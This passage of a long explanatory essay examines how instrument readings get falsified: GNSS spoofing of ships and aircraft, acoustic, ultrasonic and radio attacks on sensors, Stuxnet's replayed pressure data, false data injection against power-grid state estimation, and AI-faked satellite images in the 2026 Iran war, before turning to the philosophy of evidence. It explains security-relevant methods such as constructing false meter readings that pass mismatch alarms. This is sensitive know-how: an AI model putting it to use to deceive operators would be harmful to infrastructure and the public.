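Lloyd's List Intelligence, another tracking firm, counted far fewer affected ships than Windward on 28 February. Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* reports 276 ships that day, and 655 ships and 1,735 incidents in total over the first days of the war. One reason for the lower count is that Lloyd's List Intelligence included only cargo-carrying ships, whereas Windward's examples include tugs and offshore vessels. The ships in the Lloyd's count falsely appeared to be off ports, so the count mainly measures spoofing.

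By 7 March the total had reached 3,719 incidents and 2,694 vessels, according to Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise*. The vessel total is probably a sum of daily counts, with many ships counted several times. If it counted each ship once, about 2,000 new ships would have been added to the first 655 within a few days, but the daily counts were only 303 on 6 March and 559 on 7 March. Lloyd's List places about 1,540 of the 3,719 incidents off particular countries, mostly the Emirates, and says that "jamming" fabricated the ships' locations there, which means those incidents were spoofing. The rest may include both jamming and spoofing.

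The interference continued through the year. Insurance Journal's *Ships’ Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that in May about 120 ships appeared in a circle inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots without changing position. The article calls this jamming as well, but false positions and speeds point to spoofing. In August, UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) said that reports of interference, which it did not divide by type, were below their March peak. Traffic through the strait had fallen by about 90 percent by then, so there were also fewer ships to report interference. JMIC wrote on 12 November that interference had increased again in the Gulf. Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that up to 1,000 ships a day are affected near Hormuz, again without separating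 the types, and that shipping companies are retraining crews in traditional navigation.

Experts disagree about who is responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American that he was "quite certain" the spoofing came from Iran. Faragher thought that neighbouring countries were most likely trying to throw Iranian drones off course, and that Iran was also trying to close the strait. Humphreys's laboratory thinks both sides are probably interfering. Ships in the Gulf may therefore be getting false positions from governments that do not intend to harm them.

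### The Baltic and the airlines

GPS jamming over the Baltic has become almost normal since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Andersen (2026), in *I Sverige registrerede man store mængder GPS-jamming i weekenden*. There is also some evidence of spoofing. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026) describes software that searches AIS data for tracks typical of spoofing. The software found recurrent patterns near Kaliningrad, St Petersburg and Murmansk. It also flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may be data faults.

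Aircraft crews reported strong interference near Stockholm on 21 and 22 November 2026. The Swedish Transport Agency saw no sign of a natural cause such as a solar storm but would not blame a foreign state without concrete evidence, according to InternetUA's *У Балтійському регіоні зафіксували масштабні збої GPS* (2026). A Danish naval officer, Johannes Riber, suspected Russia. An analyst cited in Katola's *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (2026) thought the source was a ship in the Baltic with its tracker off. Katola also describes a Finnair flight that had to climb again when interference disrupted its approach to Kuopio, Finland. Press reports call the Stockholm interference jamming, but the map with Katola's article does not establish the type of interference, since it marks areas where more than 10 percent of aircraft had GPS trouble.

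Wallenrud (2026) reports in *140 flyg tappade GPS över Nordsjön* that 140 passenger flights over the North Sea lost their GPS signal for 19 minutes. Jamming causes this kind of signal loss. An expert blamed a Russian warship, although the technical data were not enough to link the ship to the interference.

Counts for aviation as a whole vary even more than those for shipping. The table adds figures from RTÉ's *Why planes are getting 'lost' due to GPS spoofing and jamming* and EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. ICAO is the UN's aviation agency, and IATA is the airlines' trade association.

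| Figure | Period | Jamming or spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 flights, estimated by a workgroup (EconoTimes) | One month | Spoofing |
| 220 percent rise in signal losses, from IATA data (Hunt) | 2021 to 2024 | Loss of signal, so mainly jamming |
| 140 flights over the North Sea (Wallenrud) | 19 minutes | Loss of signal, so probably jamming |
| 36,253 events recorded by ICAO (EconoTimes) | January 2023 to September 2024 | Not separated |
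| 430,000 incidents (RTÉ) | 2024 | Both together |

The ICAO and RTÉ figures can't be counts of the same thing, because ICAO's comes to about 1,700 events a month and RTÉ's to about 36,000. RTÉ also says that interference affected between 700 and 1,350 flights a day. The workgroup's 41,000 spoofed flights in a month come to about 1,350 a day, so RTÉ's range may refer to spoofing alone. The trend is clearer than the total number of incidents. IATA found that incidents, again of both kinds, were nearly three times as frequent in 2025 as in 2023.

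A commercial pilot told Hunt that the aircraft's position on the map had shifted by up to a mile, and that false altitudes had set off commands to pull up when there was nothing to avoid.

### Sensors that respond to the wrong thing

A spoofer sends a satellite receiver false versions of the radio signals it is designed to pick up. A transduction attack instead makes a sensor respond to something it was not designed to measure.

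Sound can create a false signal in the accelerometer of a phone or car. The accelerometer contains a microscopic weight on springs. When the device accelerates, the weight lags behind, and a circuit measures how far it has moved. The weight swings most easily at its resonant frequency, which is (1/2π)√(k/m) for spring stiffness k and mass m. Sound at that frequency pushes the weight slightly on every swing, like someone pushing a child on a playground swing, so a fairly quiet sound can produce a large movement.

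The accelerometer's circuit measures the weight's position at regular intervals. If the weight makes a whole number of swings between measurements, the circuit always measures it at the same point of its swing. The software then receives readings of a steady acceleration instead of a vibration, and a phone lying on a table appears to be speeding up. Researchers controlled a phone's accelerometer readings with sounds hidden in an online video, which the phone played through its own speaker, so the attacker did not have to be in the room.

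Many microphones respond to ultrasound, which people can't hear. The electronics should filter it out, but they also distort it slightly, so an input voltage v produces an output of roughly av + dv², where a and d are constants. If the amplitude of an ultrasonic tone follows the waveform of speech, the squared term contains a copy of that speech at audible frequencies. In an attack called DolphinAttack, researchers used this effect to give inaudible commands to Siri, Alexa and an Audi's voice-controlled navigation system.

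A thermocouple measures temperature with two wires of different metals joined at one end. Common types produce only about 40 millionths of a volt per degree Celsius, so an amplifier has to enlarge the signal. The wires also pick up radio waves, which the amplifier can turn into a steady voltage that the software converts into a temperature. In one demonstration the display showed −1,409°F (about −801°C), which is 527°C below absolute zero. Any sensible filter would reject that value, but a false rise of five degrees, the size of the second jump at Charles de Gaulle, is plausible and needs only about 200 millionths of a volt at the sensor.

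*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on attacks that feed sensors false signals, gives 7.7 metres as the longest demonstrated range for a sound attack on a sensor other than a microphone, though some researchers have suggested that intense sound could disturb sensors from a mile away. Lasers have put false signals into microphones from up to 25 metres away. Radio attacks can reach further along cables, but the attacker generally has to know which frequencies a particular device's wiring picks up, which usually means testing the device beforehand.

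*SenTrojan* (2026) reports that transduction attacks often work on only one kind of sensor and that their effect tends to fade when the signal stops. This helps explain why satellite spoofing is a daily problem in several seas while most known transduction attacks have happened in laboratories. All GPS receivers accept the same public signal format, so one transmitter can spoof the positions of hundreds of ships. A transduction attacker has to study a particular model of sensor, get close to it and stay there.

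*SenTrojan* investigates getting around these limits by hiding a malicious circuit inside the sensor, so that a previously resistant model responds to a chosen physical trigger. The attacker would need access to the sensor before its owner installed it. The device would then no longer be intact, and a careful enough inspection could in principle find the extra circuit.

### Why encryption does not help

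Encryption keeps outsiders from reading data, and a digital signature shows that nobody has altered the data since it was signed. Both protect a reading only after the sensor has produced it. In a transduction attack, as with the heated thermometer, the reading is false from the start, and a secure processor will sign it anyway. Testing the software for bugs won't reveal the attack either, because the software correctly processes the voltage it receives.

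Cryptography can help when a sensor receives signals from another device. A car and its wireless key can share a secret, and a satellite can sign its messages. But cryptography can't authenticate the air temperature around a thermometer or the motion an accelerometer measures, so these sensors can only respond to whatever reaches them.

Engineers therefore have to account for the physics of the sensor. After researchers reported the accelerometer flaw, one manufacturer advised customers to fasten the circuit board more firmly near the sensor, which moves the board's vibrations out of the range that nearby speakers can easily excite. Sensors could also output more than the final number, such as whether they detected a strong vibration at their own resonant frequency. Software could then flag suspicious readings or compare them with readings from a sensor that works on a different physical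 principle.

Any automatic test for suspicious readings will sometimes reject true ones. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, found that one of its algorithms had been wrongly flagging real readings from a temperature sensor in Alaska as errors and discarding them.

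## False data between the sensor and the screen

An adversary can also leave the sensor and its surroundings alone and replace the readings on their way to the screen, for example by replaying old data. If software compares readings from many meters, the adversary may have to invent a whole set of readings that agree with each other. With images and archives, the adversary can sometimes succeed just by withholding the items that would contradict a false claim.

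### Replayed readings at Natanz

Stuxnet, which antivirus researchers discovered in 2010, is malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's centrifuges spun uranium hexafluoride gas at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Pipes connected them in groups of 164, called cascades. A centrifuge's rotor can break if the gas pressure rises much above its normal near-vacuum, so a protection system measured the pressure, closed valves around failing centrifuges and released excess gas. Operators watched screens that showed running centrifuges as green dots and those the system had shut off as grey dots.

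Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control system security, found two separate attacks in the code. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that the earlier one raised the gas pressure and the later one, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors.

The pressure attack used code in the plant's controllers, the industrial computers that operated the valves. The code first recorded 21 seconds of incoming sensor values, then played them in a loop, which the control-room screens showed as current data. Meanwhile, the code closed valves so that gas kept entering the cascade but could not flow out at either end.

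*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, describes the same procedure in the oldest known version of the malware, which used 21 snapshots taken one second apart. The code closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade, and the attackers apparently expected the pressure to reach five times the normal level. A replay is convincing only if the recording comes from a normal period, so the code first waited about a month, until the valves had stopped changing and most pressures were in the expected range.

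The loop contained the small fluctuations of real pressure readings, so it didn't raise the suspicion that a reading frozen at one value might have. It repeated exactly every 21 seconds, but an operator glancing at a screen had little chance of noticing. Random noise never repeats exactly, so anyone who had saved a few minutes of the data and looked for repeats could have found the replay.

The plant's automatic alarms could not help, because the alarm software took its data from the same controllers as the operators' screens, and the attackers had replaced that data. Each of the 15 stages of a cascade also had its own pressure controller, which could open a valve to release gas. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the attackers altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure, however high, registered as normal.

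Langner published his finding about the recorded data in November 2010. Langner (2011) notes that Symantec confirmed it three months later in an update of its own analysis, and complains that he got no credit. But he and Symantec disagree about what operators saw during the attack on rotor speed.

In that attack, the code sped the rotors up to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it spent 50 minutes slowing them almost to a standstill, at 120 revolutions per minute, and bringing them back up. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*, the malware had recorded the normal speeds and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. In his account, the code suspended the plant's own control program, which normally updated the speed values in the controller's memory, so any screen would have kept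 showing the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is constant in normal operation, so a frozen number would have looked right.

Both accounts may be partly correct, since Symantec places the playback on the Windows computer that communicated with the controllers, while Langner's argument is mostly about the controllers themselves. In either case, a speed display would have shown a normal value. It isn't certain that Natanz had such a display, because Langner could not find the relevant monitoring software on any screen in photographs and videos of the control rooms.

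Slowing at least 164 centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and speeding them up again noticeably changes their sound, and Langner thinks experienced staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The sound reached them without passing through a controller, so the malware could not falsify it.

A suspicious engineer would probably have started by reading the program in the controller. But when someone used an infected computer to request a copy of a program block that the malware had altered, the malware returned a copy without its additions. The screens, the alarms and the usual means of inspecting the controllers were therefore all compromised. However, Langner's laboratory found unexplained traffic between an infected computer and a controller every five seconds, and he thinks staff at Natanz could have found it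 within hours if they had analysed the connection properly.

Iran's centrifuges also broke often without any sabotage. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put the failure rate at up to ten percent a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*. At ten percent, the roughly 4,000 centrifuges running in summer 2010 would have had more than one failure a day. Grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. Langner argues that the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out rather than destroy them all at once, because a mass failure would have led Iranian engineers to the cause.

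The extent of Stuxnet's damage is unclear. The institute found that at least 11 cascades in one part of the plant suffered a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010. But nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the malware infected, and Langner concedes that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the pressure attack had worked.

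An antivirus company discovered the malware, rather than anyone doing a cross-check at the plant. Someone had submitted the early version to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. Later versions could copy themselves between computers, and in 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian firm, came across one.

Another piece of malware, whose main components date from 2005, targeted calculations. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes how it altered the results of high-precision calculation software and spread through a network, apparently so that every computer in a facility would produce the same wrong answer. An engineer who doubted a result and repeated the calculation on a colleague's computer would have got the same wrong answer. The shared network was a common dependence, a part on which seemingly separate channels all rely. In *Fast16 Malware*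 (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier says that the malware was probably American and that it was used against Iran years before Stuxnet.

### False readings that agree with one another

Replay works well if the adversary can replace every reading that people might compare. It works less well on a power grid, where demand changes all day and hundreds of meters measure connected quantities. If an adversary replayed yesterday's data on only a few meters, those readings would conflict with today's readings from neighbouring meters.

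A grid's control centre uses these connections to check its data. It first describes the condition of the grid with a short list of numbers, called the state. In a simplified model, these are the voltage angles, which describe the timing of the alternating current at each bus (a junction of the grid) and determine how much power flows along each line. The meters and the state are related by

z = Hx + e

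Here x is the list of n state values, z is the list of m meter readings and e is the meters' random error. The matrix H has m rows and n columns and depends on the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. There are usually many more readings than state values, so a computer can calculate the state that best fits the readings and measure how badly it fits.

The best-fitting state is x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The mismatch is z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. An alarm sounds if its size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Engineers set τ so that ordinary meter noise rarely triggers the alarm.

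Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an adversary can get past this alarm. Suppose the adversary adds a list of false amounts, a, to the readings and chooses a = Hc, where c is any list of n numbers. The estimated state then changes from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new mismatch is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the mismatch is unchanged. If the original readings did not set off the alarm, the false ones won't either. Hc is exactly how the readings would change if the state of the grid really had changed by c, so a test that uses only these readings and H cannot distinguish the false change from a real one.

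Engineers had designed the alarm to detect faults. A broken meter usually disagrees with its neighbours because nothing coordinates its error with theirs. In a longer article with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that existing methods could handle some groups of related bad readings, but that all of them still relied on a large mismatch to detect them.

For example, suppose two power lines supply a town. Meters 1 and 2 measure the power on the first and second lines, x₁ and x₂. Meter 3, at the town, measures the total, x₁ + x₂. The lines actually carry 10 and 20 megawatts, the meters are equally accurate, and the alarm sounds if the size of the mismatch exceeds 1 megawatt.

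| False amounts added | Readings | Estimated x₁ and x₂ | Mismatch at each meter | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| (0, 0, 3) | 10, 20, 33 | 11, 21 | −1, −1, 1 | Yes |
| (3, 0, 3) | 13, 20, 33 | 13, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | No |
| (3, −3, 0) | 13, 17, 30 | 13, 17 | 0, 0, 0 | No |

If the adversary changes only meter 3, its reading no longer equals the sum of the other two. The computer's best-fit estimate then matches none of the three readings. The size of the mismatch is √3, or about 1.7 megawatts, so the alarm sounds. All three readings differ from the estimate by the same amount, so operators can tell that something is wrong but not which meter is at fault.

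Adding 3 megawatts to the readings of meters 1 and 3 leaves no mismatch. In this example Hc is (c₁, c₂, c₁ + c₂), so c = (1, 0) gives the pattern (1, 0, 1), and the adversary can scale it by any amount. Operators would conclude that the first line carries 13 megawatts and that the town uses 33.

Making meter 3, which measures the total, impossible to alter would not prevent an attack, because the adversary can use c = (1, −1), which gives the pattern (1, −1, 0). In the last row of the table, the total is still correct at 30 megawatts, but the second line appears to carry 17 when it carries 20. If that line could safely carry only 18, operators would not see that they had overloaded it.

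Protecting meters 1 and 2 prevents this attack, because their readings determine x₁ and x₂. The adversary can still alter meter 3, but any change larger than the noise will set off the alarm. Protecting meters 1 and 3 would work equally well, because subtracting x₁ from the total gives x₂. On a real grid, the protected meters alone must be enough to determine the whole state, which takes at least n of them. A separate problem is how many bad sensors a system can tolerate when its operators don't know in advance which ones to trust.

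Liu and colleagues proved that an undetectable attack always exists if the adversary controls more than m − n meters. In the example, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. A standard test grid with 300 buses has 1,122 meters and about 300 state values, so an attack is guaranteed there only if the adversary controls more than 800 meters. An adversary who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby state values. In simulations on that grid, 10 meters were usually enough to introduce a chosen error into one state value. If any error would do, four were enough, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about a tenth of a second.

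The false amounts do not have to match Hc exactly. The alarm tolerates some mismatch because real meters are noisy, and Liu and colleagues showed that an adversary can use this tolerance to introduce further errors.

### How realistic the grid attack is

Liu and colleagues acknowledged several difficulties with the attack. The adversary has to know H, which power companies normally keep in well-protected control centres and which changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid. Many of the meters are behind fences in substations. Experienced operators might notice something odd in false data that passes the software's checks. The linear equation z = Hx + e is also an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids.

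False readings that mislead operators damage equipment only if the operators respond by changing which power stations run and that change pushes too much power through a real line. *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack* (Liang, Sankar and Kosut, 2015) simulated this with a more realistic, nonlinear model and found that an attacker could overload lines by making moderate amounts of demand appear to move from place to place.

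A later study by a group that included Sankar and Kosut made the danger look much smaller. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated grid of 2,000 buses covering Texas and added a rule that real operators normally follow. The rule, called N-1 reliability, requires the grid to stay within its limits if any single line or generator fails, which leaves spare capacity on the lines. In the study's example, the busiest part of the grid carried only 77 percent of its rated power at the hour of peak demand. An attack of the earlier kind did not change how the operators ran the power stations, so it caused no overloads.

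Chu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knew everything about the control centre's software. They tried to overload 25 lines and transformers that were already close to their limits in the operators' what-if calculations, and succeeded with 8. Most of the overloads were below 10 percent, and each could occur only if another particular line or transformer had failed. An attacker would have to wait for that failure or cause it physically, and someone able to cut several lines can black out an area without falsifying any data. One of the attacks also required control of the meters at more than 800 buses.

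The attack still deceived the operators, whose screens showed a grid that could survive any single failure when the real one no longer could. Damage would then have required a chance failure or a second attack.

Attackers may now need less inside knowledge. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) criticises many earlier studies for assuming that every bus has sensors, and some for assuming that the attacker can alter all of them. Its simulated attacker controlled between 10 and 100 percent of the sensors on the 300-bus test grid and had no map of the network. A machine-learning system learned from past readings how power and voltage normally vary together, and used these patterns to produce plausible false readings.

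On average, these false readings got past ten machine-learning detectors 84 percent of the time and past the standard mismatch test 83 percent of the time. By the researchers' measure, they distorted the operators' picture of where people were using electricity by an average of 22 percent. But to deceive operators for several hours, an attacker has to pass the test repeatedly. The chance of getting four sets of readings in a row past the mismatch test would be just under half if each attempt were independent, but they probably aren't, since an attack that works once is likely to work again under similar conditions. Islam and colleagues measured the error in the operators' picture rather than overloaded lines, so their result doesn't contradict that of Chu and colleagues.

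All these results come from simulations. They show convincingly that agreement among meters is weak evidence of accuracy when an adversary controls enough of them, but they give much less support to the claim that such an adversary could easily black out a well-run grid. An attacker with a government's resources might still manage it. Stuxnet's developers knew the layout and equipment of Natanz in great detail, and Langner thinks they must have tested their code on working centrifuges.

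### Fabricated satellite images in the Iran war

Satellite images let people far from a war check claims about what an attack destroyed. During the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, people published many fake images. With AI tools, anyone could easily add fire or rubble to a real picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps.

The best-known fake came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper aligned with the Iranian state. It posted "before" and "after" images of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site was a US naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. In the "after" image, buildings had changed shape and the debris formed a repetitive pattern. A report by the news agency AFP in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn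 also mentions a row of cars parked in identical positions in the genuine and manipulated pictures.

Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there. The newspaper had named the wrong country and used a fabricated picture, but anyone who concluded from the fake that no strike had happened would also have been wrong.

DW examined two other images that supposedly showed burning oil fields in Qatar. One had the visible watermark of Gemini, Google's AI model, in a corner, and its fire and smoke did not look the way they would from orbit. An AI-detection tool rated it as probably fake with 73 percent confidence, although such tools also flag some genuine images. The other came from an account on X that used the name and logo of MizarVision, a real satellite-imagery company in Shanghai. The smoke plumes in that image were nearly identical copies of one another,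 and Google Earth showed the same oil tanks without smoke. MizarVision had said in February that any account using its name on X was an impostor.

Another fake image appeared to show that American and Israeli jets had bombed a picture of an aircraft painted on the ground. The information-warfare analyst Tal Hagin noticed that the coordinates printed on the image were gibberish, and AFP detected SynthID in it, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI tools.

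Most of these fakes were exposed because the forger was careless. A careful forger can use software that adds no watermark and can copy real coordinates. Comparing the image with an older picture works only if the forger started from one that the public can find. Even then, it doesn't prove that the damage is false, since a real bomb might have fallen after the older picture was taken. A new image of the same place is better evidence. When images appeared online of a burning passenger terminal in Niger during an attack on Niamey airport, the satellite company Vantor used its own pictures of the airport to help confirm that the images were fake.

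Fresh satellite images of the Middle East were becoming harder to get. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears* reports that Planet Labs, which operates the largest fleet of Earth observation satellites, extended its delay on high-resolution images from four days to two weeks. The delay covered all of Iran, the Gulf states and allied military bases. Vantor blocked images of US and allied bases. According to DW, satellite companies wanted to stop anyone from using their images to choose targets. Planet Labs and Vantor both denied acting on government orders.

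These restrictions may have protected people on the ground, but they gave fakes more time to spread. The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, though most may not have been satellite pictures. A fake satellite image posted at the start of a two-week delay could circulate for two weeks before the public could compare it with a new high-resolution picture from Planet Labs. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, says in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026) that the restrictions significantly delayed verification.

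A picture's appearance in several respected news outlets is weak confirmation that it is real, because they may all have bought it from the same source. Der Spiegel removed several pictures, very likely AI-generated, from its coverage of Iran. They came from an agency called SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French agency. The same supply chain affected Die Zeit, Stern and other outlets.

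The existence of so many fakes also made it easier to reject genuine pictures. After the strike that killed more than a hundred girls at a school in Minab, some opposition media and members of the Iranian diaspora dismissed verified images of the victims as AI-generated. Mahsa Alimardani, of the human rights organisation WITNESS, says they relied on impressions, such as that the lighting was "too good". Signed images might have helped, but most phones do not yet produce them.

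### Misleading by omission

Deleting a few genuine readings can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a factory's 24 hourly pollution readings must average below 50. The readings are 40 for 20 hours and 130 for the other four, so the average is 55, which is over the limit. If the manager deletes two of the high readings, the average of the remaining 22 is about 48, which is under the limit.

The deletion is easy to find if the inspector knows that a day should have 24 readings and counts them. An omission is harder to find when nobody outside knows how many items there should be. Stuxnet used this kind of omission at Natanz. When an engineer on an infected computer asked for a list of the program blocks in a controller, the malware left out its own blocks. The list would have looked complete unless the engineer had a separate record of what the controller contained.

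Missing items do most harm when somebody withholds them because of what they show. A delay on all pictures of a region, like that of Planet Labs, holds back pictures of destruction and intact buildings alike. People learn less while it lasts, but it does not by itself favour one conclusion. Vantor's restriction, by contrast, depended on who used the base. Suppose each side in a war has 20 bases and attacks damage eight on each side. If a company publishes pictures of only one side's bases, the public will see eight damaged bases there and none on the other side. Readers who don't know about the restriction could conclude that the other side escaped unharmed, even though every published picture is genuine.

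If a government can publish pictures of all its bases but releases only those of undamaged ones, the omission is some evidence that the others are damaged. If a company blocks all pictures of those bases in advance, the missing pictures provide no such evidence. Outsiders can calculate when a satellite passed over a base, but they usually can't tell whether it took a picture, whether clouds hid the base or whether someone withheld the picture.

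## When an instrument reading gives a reason to believe

In most of the cases so far, somebody eventually found out that a reading or a picture was false. Most readings never get that much scrutiny, and people believe them anyway. Philosophers and sociologists have tried to say what justifies believing them, but they have usually considered instruments that go wrong by accident. Their answers need some changes to cover instruments that someone has tampered with.

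### Total and local deception

In 1641 the French philosopher René Descartes imagined that a powerful demon was deceiving him about everything, including the sky, the sounds around him and his own hands. No check could expose such a demon, because any check would rely on senses that the demon controlled. A second thermometer and the colleague who read it would both be part of the illusion. Philosophers call this kind of doubt global scepticism, because it covers every source of evidence about the world.

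In local deception, some channels are false and others are not. The usual example is a driver in a district where someone has put up dozens of fake barns, painted fronts that look real from the road. The driver can stop and look behind them. An investigator can make progress against local deception because the deceiver doesn't control all the evidence. For example, someone heated the air around a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport but did not tamper with the one at Le Bourget.

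The same deception can affect nearly all of one person's evidence but only part of another's. At Natanz, an operator who stayed in the control room had almost no reliable evidence, but someone in the centrifuge hall could have heard the rotors slowing down.

Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026), in *Deepest Fakes*, argue that the standard replies to Descartes's deceiving demon work less well for doubts about digital recordings. One reply is that people may trust their senses until they have specific evidence against them, and nobody has evidence of a demon, but there is plenty of evidence of fake videos. Another reply is that a real world explains better than a demon why stop signs look red to nearly everyone, day after day. But it is easy to explain why somebody would forge a video. They conclude that the problem is in some respects harder than Descartes's once people can cheaply make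 fakes that no examination of the content could detect.

That is plausible for a video considered on its own. However, while Descartes's victim has nobody to question, Diamantis and colleagues also argue that a court can question the person who supplied the video and look at the circumstances, as courts have long done with witnesses who might be lying.

Local deception can also keep a true belief from counting as knowledge. Suppose the driver looks at the only real barn in the district. He is right that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been looking at a painted front. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* applies this to deepfakes, which are recordings that machine learning has fabricated or altered. If a deepfake could easily have replaced a genuine clip, a viewer who trusts the clip forms a true belief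 partly by luck. *Real Fakes* likewise argues that fakes can interfere with knowledge without causing false beliefs.

*Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* points out that the philosopher Duncan Pritchard would not conclude that the risk is small just because most clips are genuine. He measures risk by how easily things could have gone wrong, not by how probable that was. His reason comes from lotteries, where someone with a one-in-ten-million chance of winning still doesn't know, before the draw, that the ticket will lose.

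An official who has to act on an instrument reading usually cares more about how likely the reading is to be correct than about whether believing it counts as knowledge. The instrument's past accuracy is a poor guide to that likelihood when an adversary can choose when to falsify readings.

### Agreement between different microscopes

In the early 1980s the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists believe in things they can see only through a microscope. Electron microscopes had shown small dark spots in blood platelets. The spots could have been real parts of the cell, or the microscope could have produced them. Technicians looked at the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope and saw spots in the same arrangement.

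An electron microscope passes a beam of electrons through the sample, while a fluorescence microscope makes parts of the sample glow. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two such different processes kept producing the same false pattern. Suppose each image is divided into 100 squares and shows spots in five of them. There are about 75 million ways to choose five squares out of 100, so two unrelated sets of random flaws would almost never match.

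Hacking had another argument, based on the tiny metal grid that held the sample. Each square carried a letter, which helped technicians find the same platelet in both microscopes. Grid makers draw the pattern at ordinary size and shrink it photographically. Anyone who looks at the grid through a microscope sees the lines and letters that the makers drew, so the microscope must be showing at least the grid correctly.

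Both arguments are good at ruling out accidents, but neither rules out an adversary who controls both images and can make them match. For example, in September 2010 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space), recorded matching signals about 3,000 km apart. A few team members had secretly produced the signal in both detectors to test their colleagues, who spent months analysing it and drafted a paper before learning that it was fake.

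When somebody may be cheating, Hacking's argument therefore also requires the instruments to be independent enough that no one person can falsify both. Using instruments that rely on different physics does not guarantee this, because both microscopes may send their images through one computer. It is also not essential, as the two airport thermometers near Paris show. It still helps against an attack on the sensors themselves, since a sound that disturbs an accelerometer probably won't affect a satellite receiver.

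Ahmed (2025) argues in *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* that direct observation is not superior in principle to indirect observation. He says an observation's reliability depends on the particular method and on the theories and assumptions behind it, and that scientists establish this reliability by testing, calibrating and cross-checking. The driver who sees the painted barns directly is still wrong, which supports Ahmed's view and shows that trusting only what people see with their own eyes would not avoid the problem.

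Ahmed also criticises the philosopher Dudley Shapere, who counted some instrument readings as direct observation. Shapere thought that scientists could observe the Sun's centre directly with neutrinos but not with light. Neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, travel from the centre to a detector on Earth almost undisturbed, while light interacts with matter many times on its way out. Ahmed is probably right that directness does not work as a general ranking of evidence, but it is more useful as a guide to guarding against adversaries, because a path with fewer intermediate steps usually gives them fewer places to interfere.

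### The experimenters' regress

In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that heavy aluminium cylinders in Maryland and near Chicago were vibrating at the same moments, apparently because gravitational waves were passing through both. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing, so either their detectors were bad or Weber was wrong.

The British sociologist Harry Collins studied the dispute and found a circular problem, which he called the experimenters' regress. A good detector is one that gives the right result, but the right result depended on whether waves that strong were reaching the Earth, and physicists could find that out only with a good detector. Collins concluded that the experiments alone could not settle the dispute, and that physicists ended it partly by judging one another's competence and reputation.

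Allan Franklin, an American physicist and philosopher, replied that scientists can test an instrument without first settling the disputed result. They can calibrate it with a known signal, look for effects they already understand, and rule out likely sources of error. They can also change what they are observing and see whether the reading changes as it should.

Weber's critics calibrated their detectors by giving the cylinders small pulses of energy. Their method of analysing the output detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses. Critics then applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber had also reported matching signals from his detector and another group's, but the two sets of data used clocks four hours apart, so the matching signals had not occurred at the same time.

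Franklin thinks that evidence and reasoned argument settled the dispute. Collins replies that a calibration pulse tests a detector only if the pulse is sufficiently like the signal in question, and somebody has to judge whether it is. For ordinary science Franklin's position seems stronger, because Weber's critics had several separate reasons for rejecting his result, not just the pulses.

Collins's point matters more when there is an adversary. Calibration assumes that an instrument behaves the same way during a test as in normal use. Gravitational waves do not change when physicists run a calibration, but Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory. Heating a thermometer raises a different problem, because the thermometer would pass calibration both the day before and the day after.

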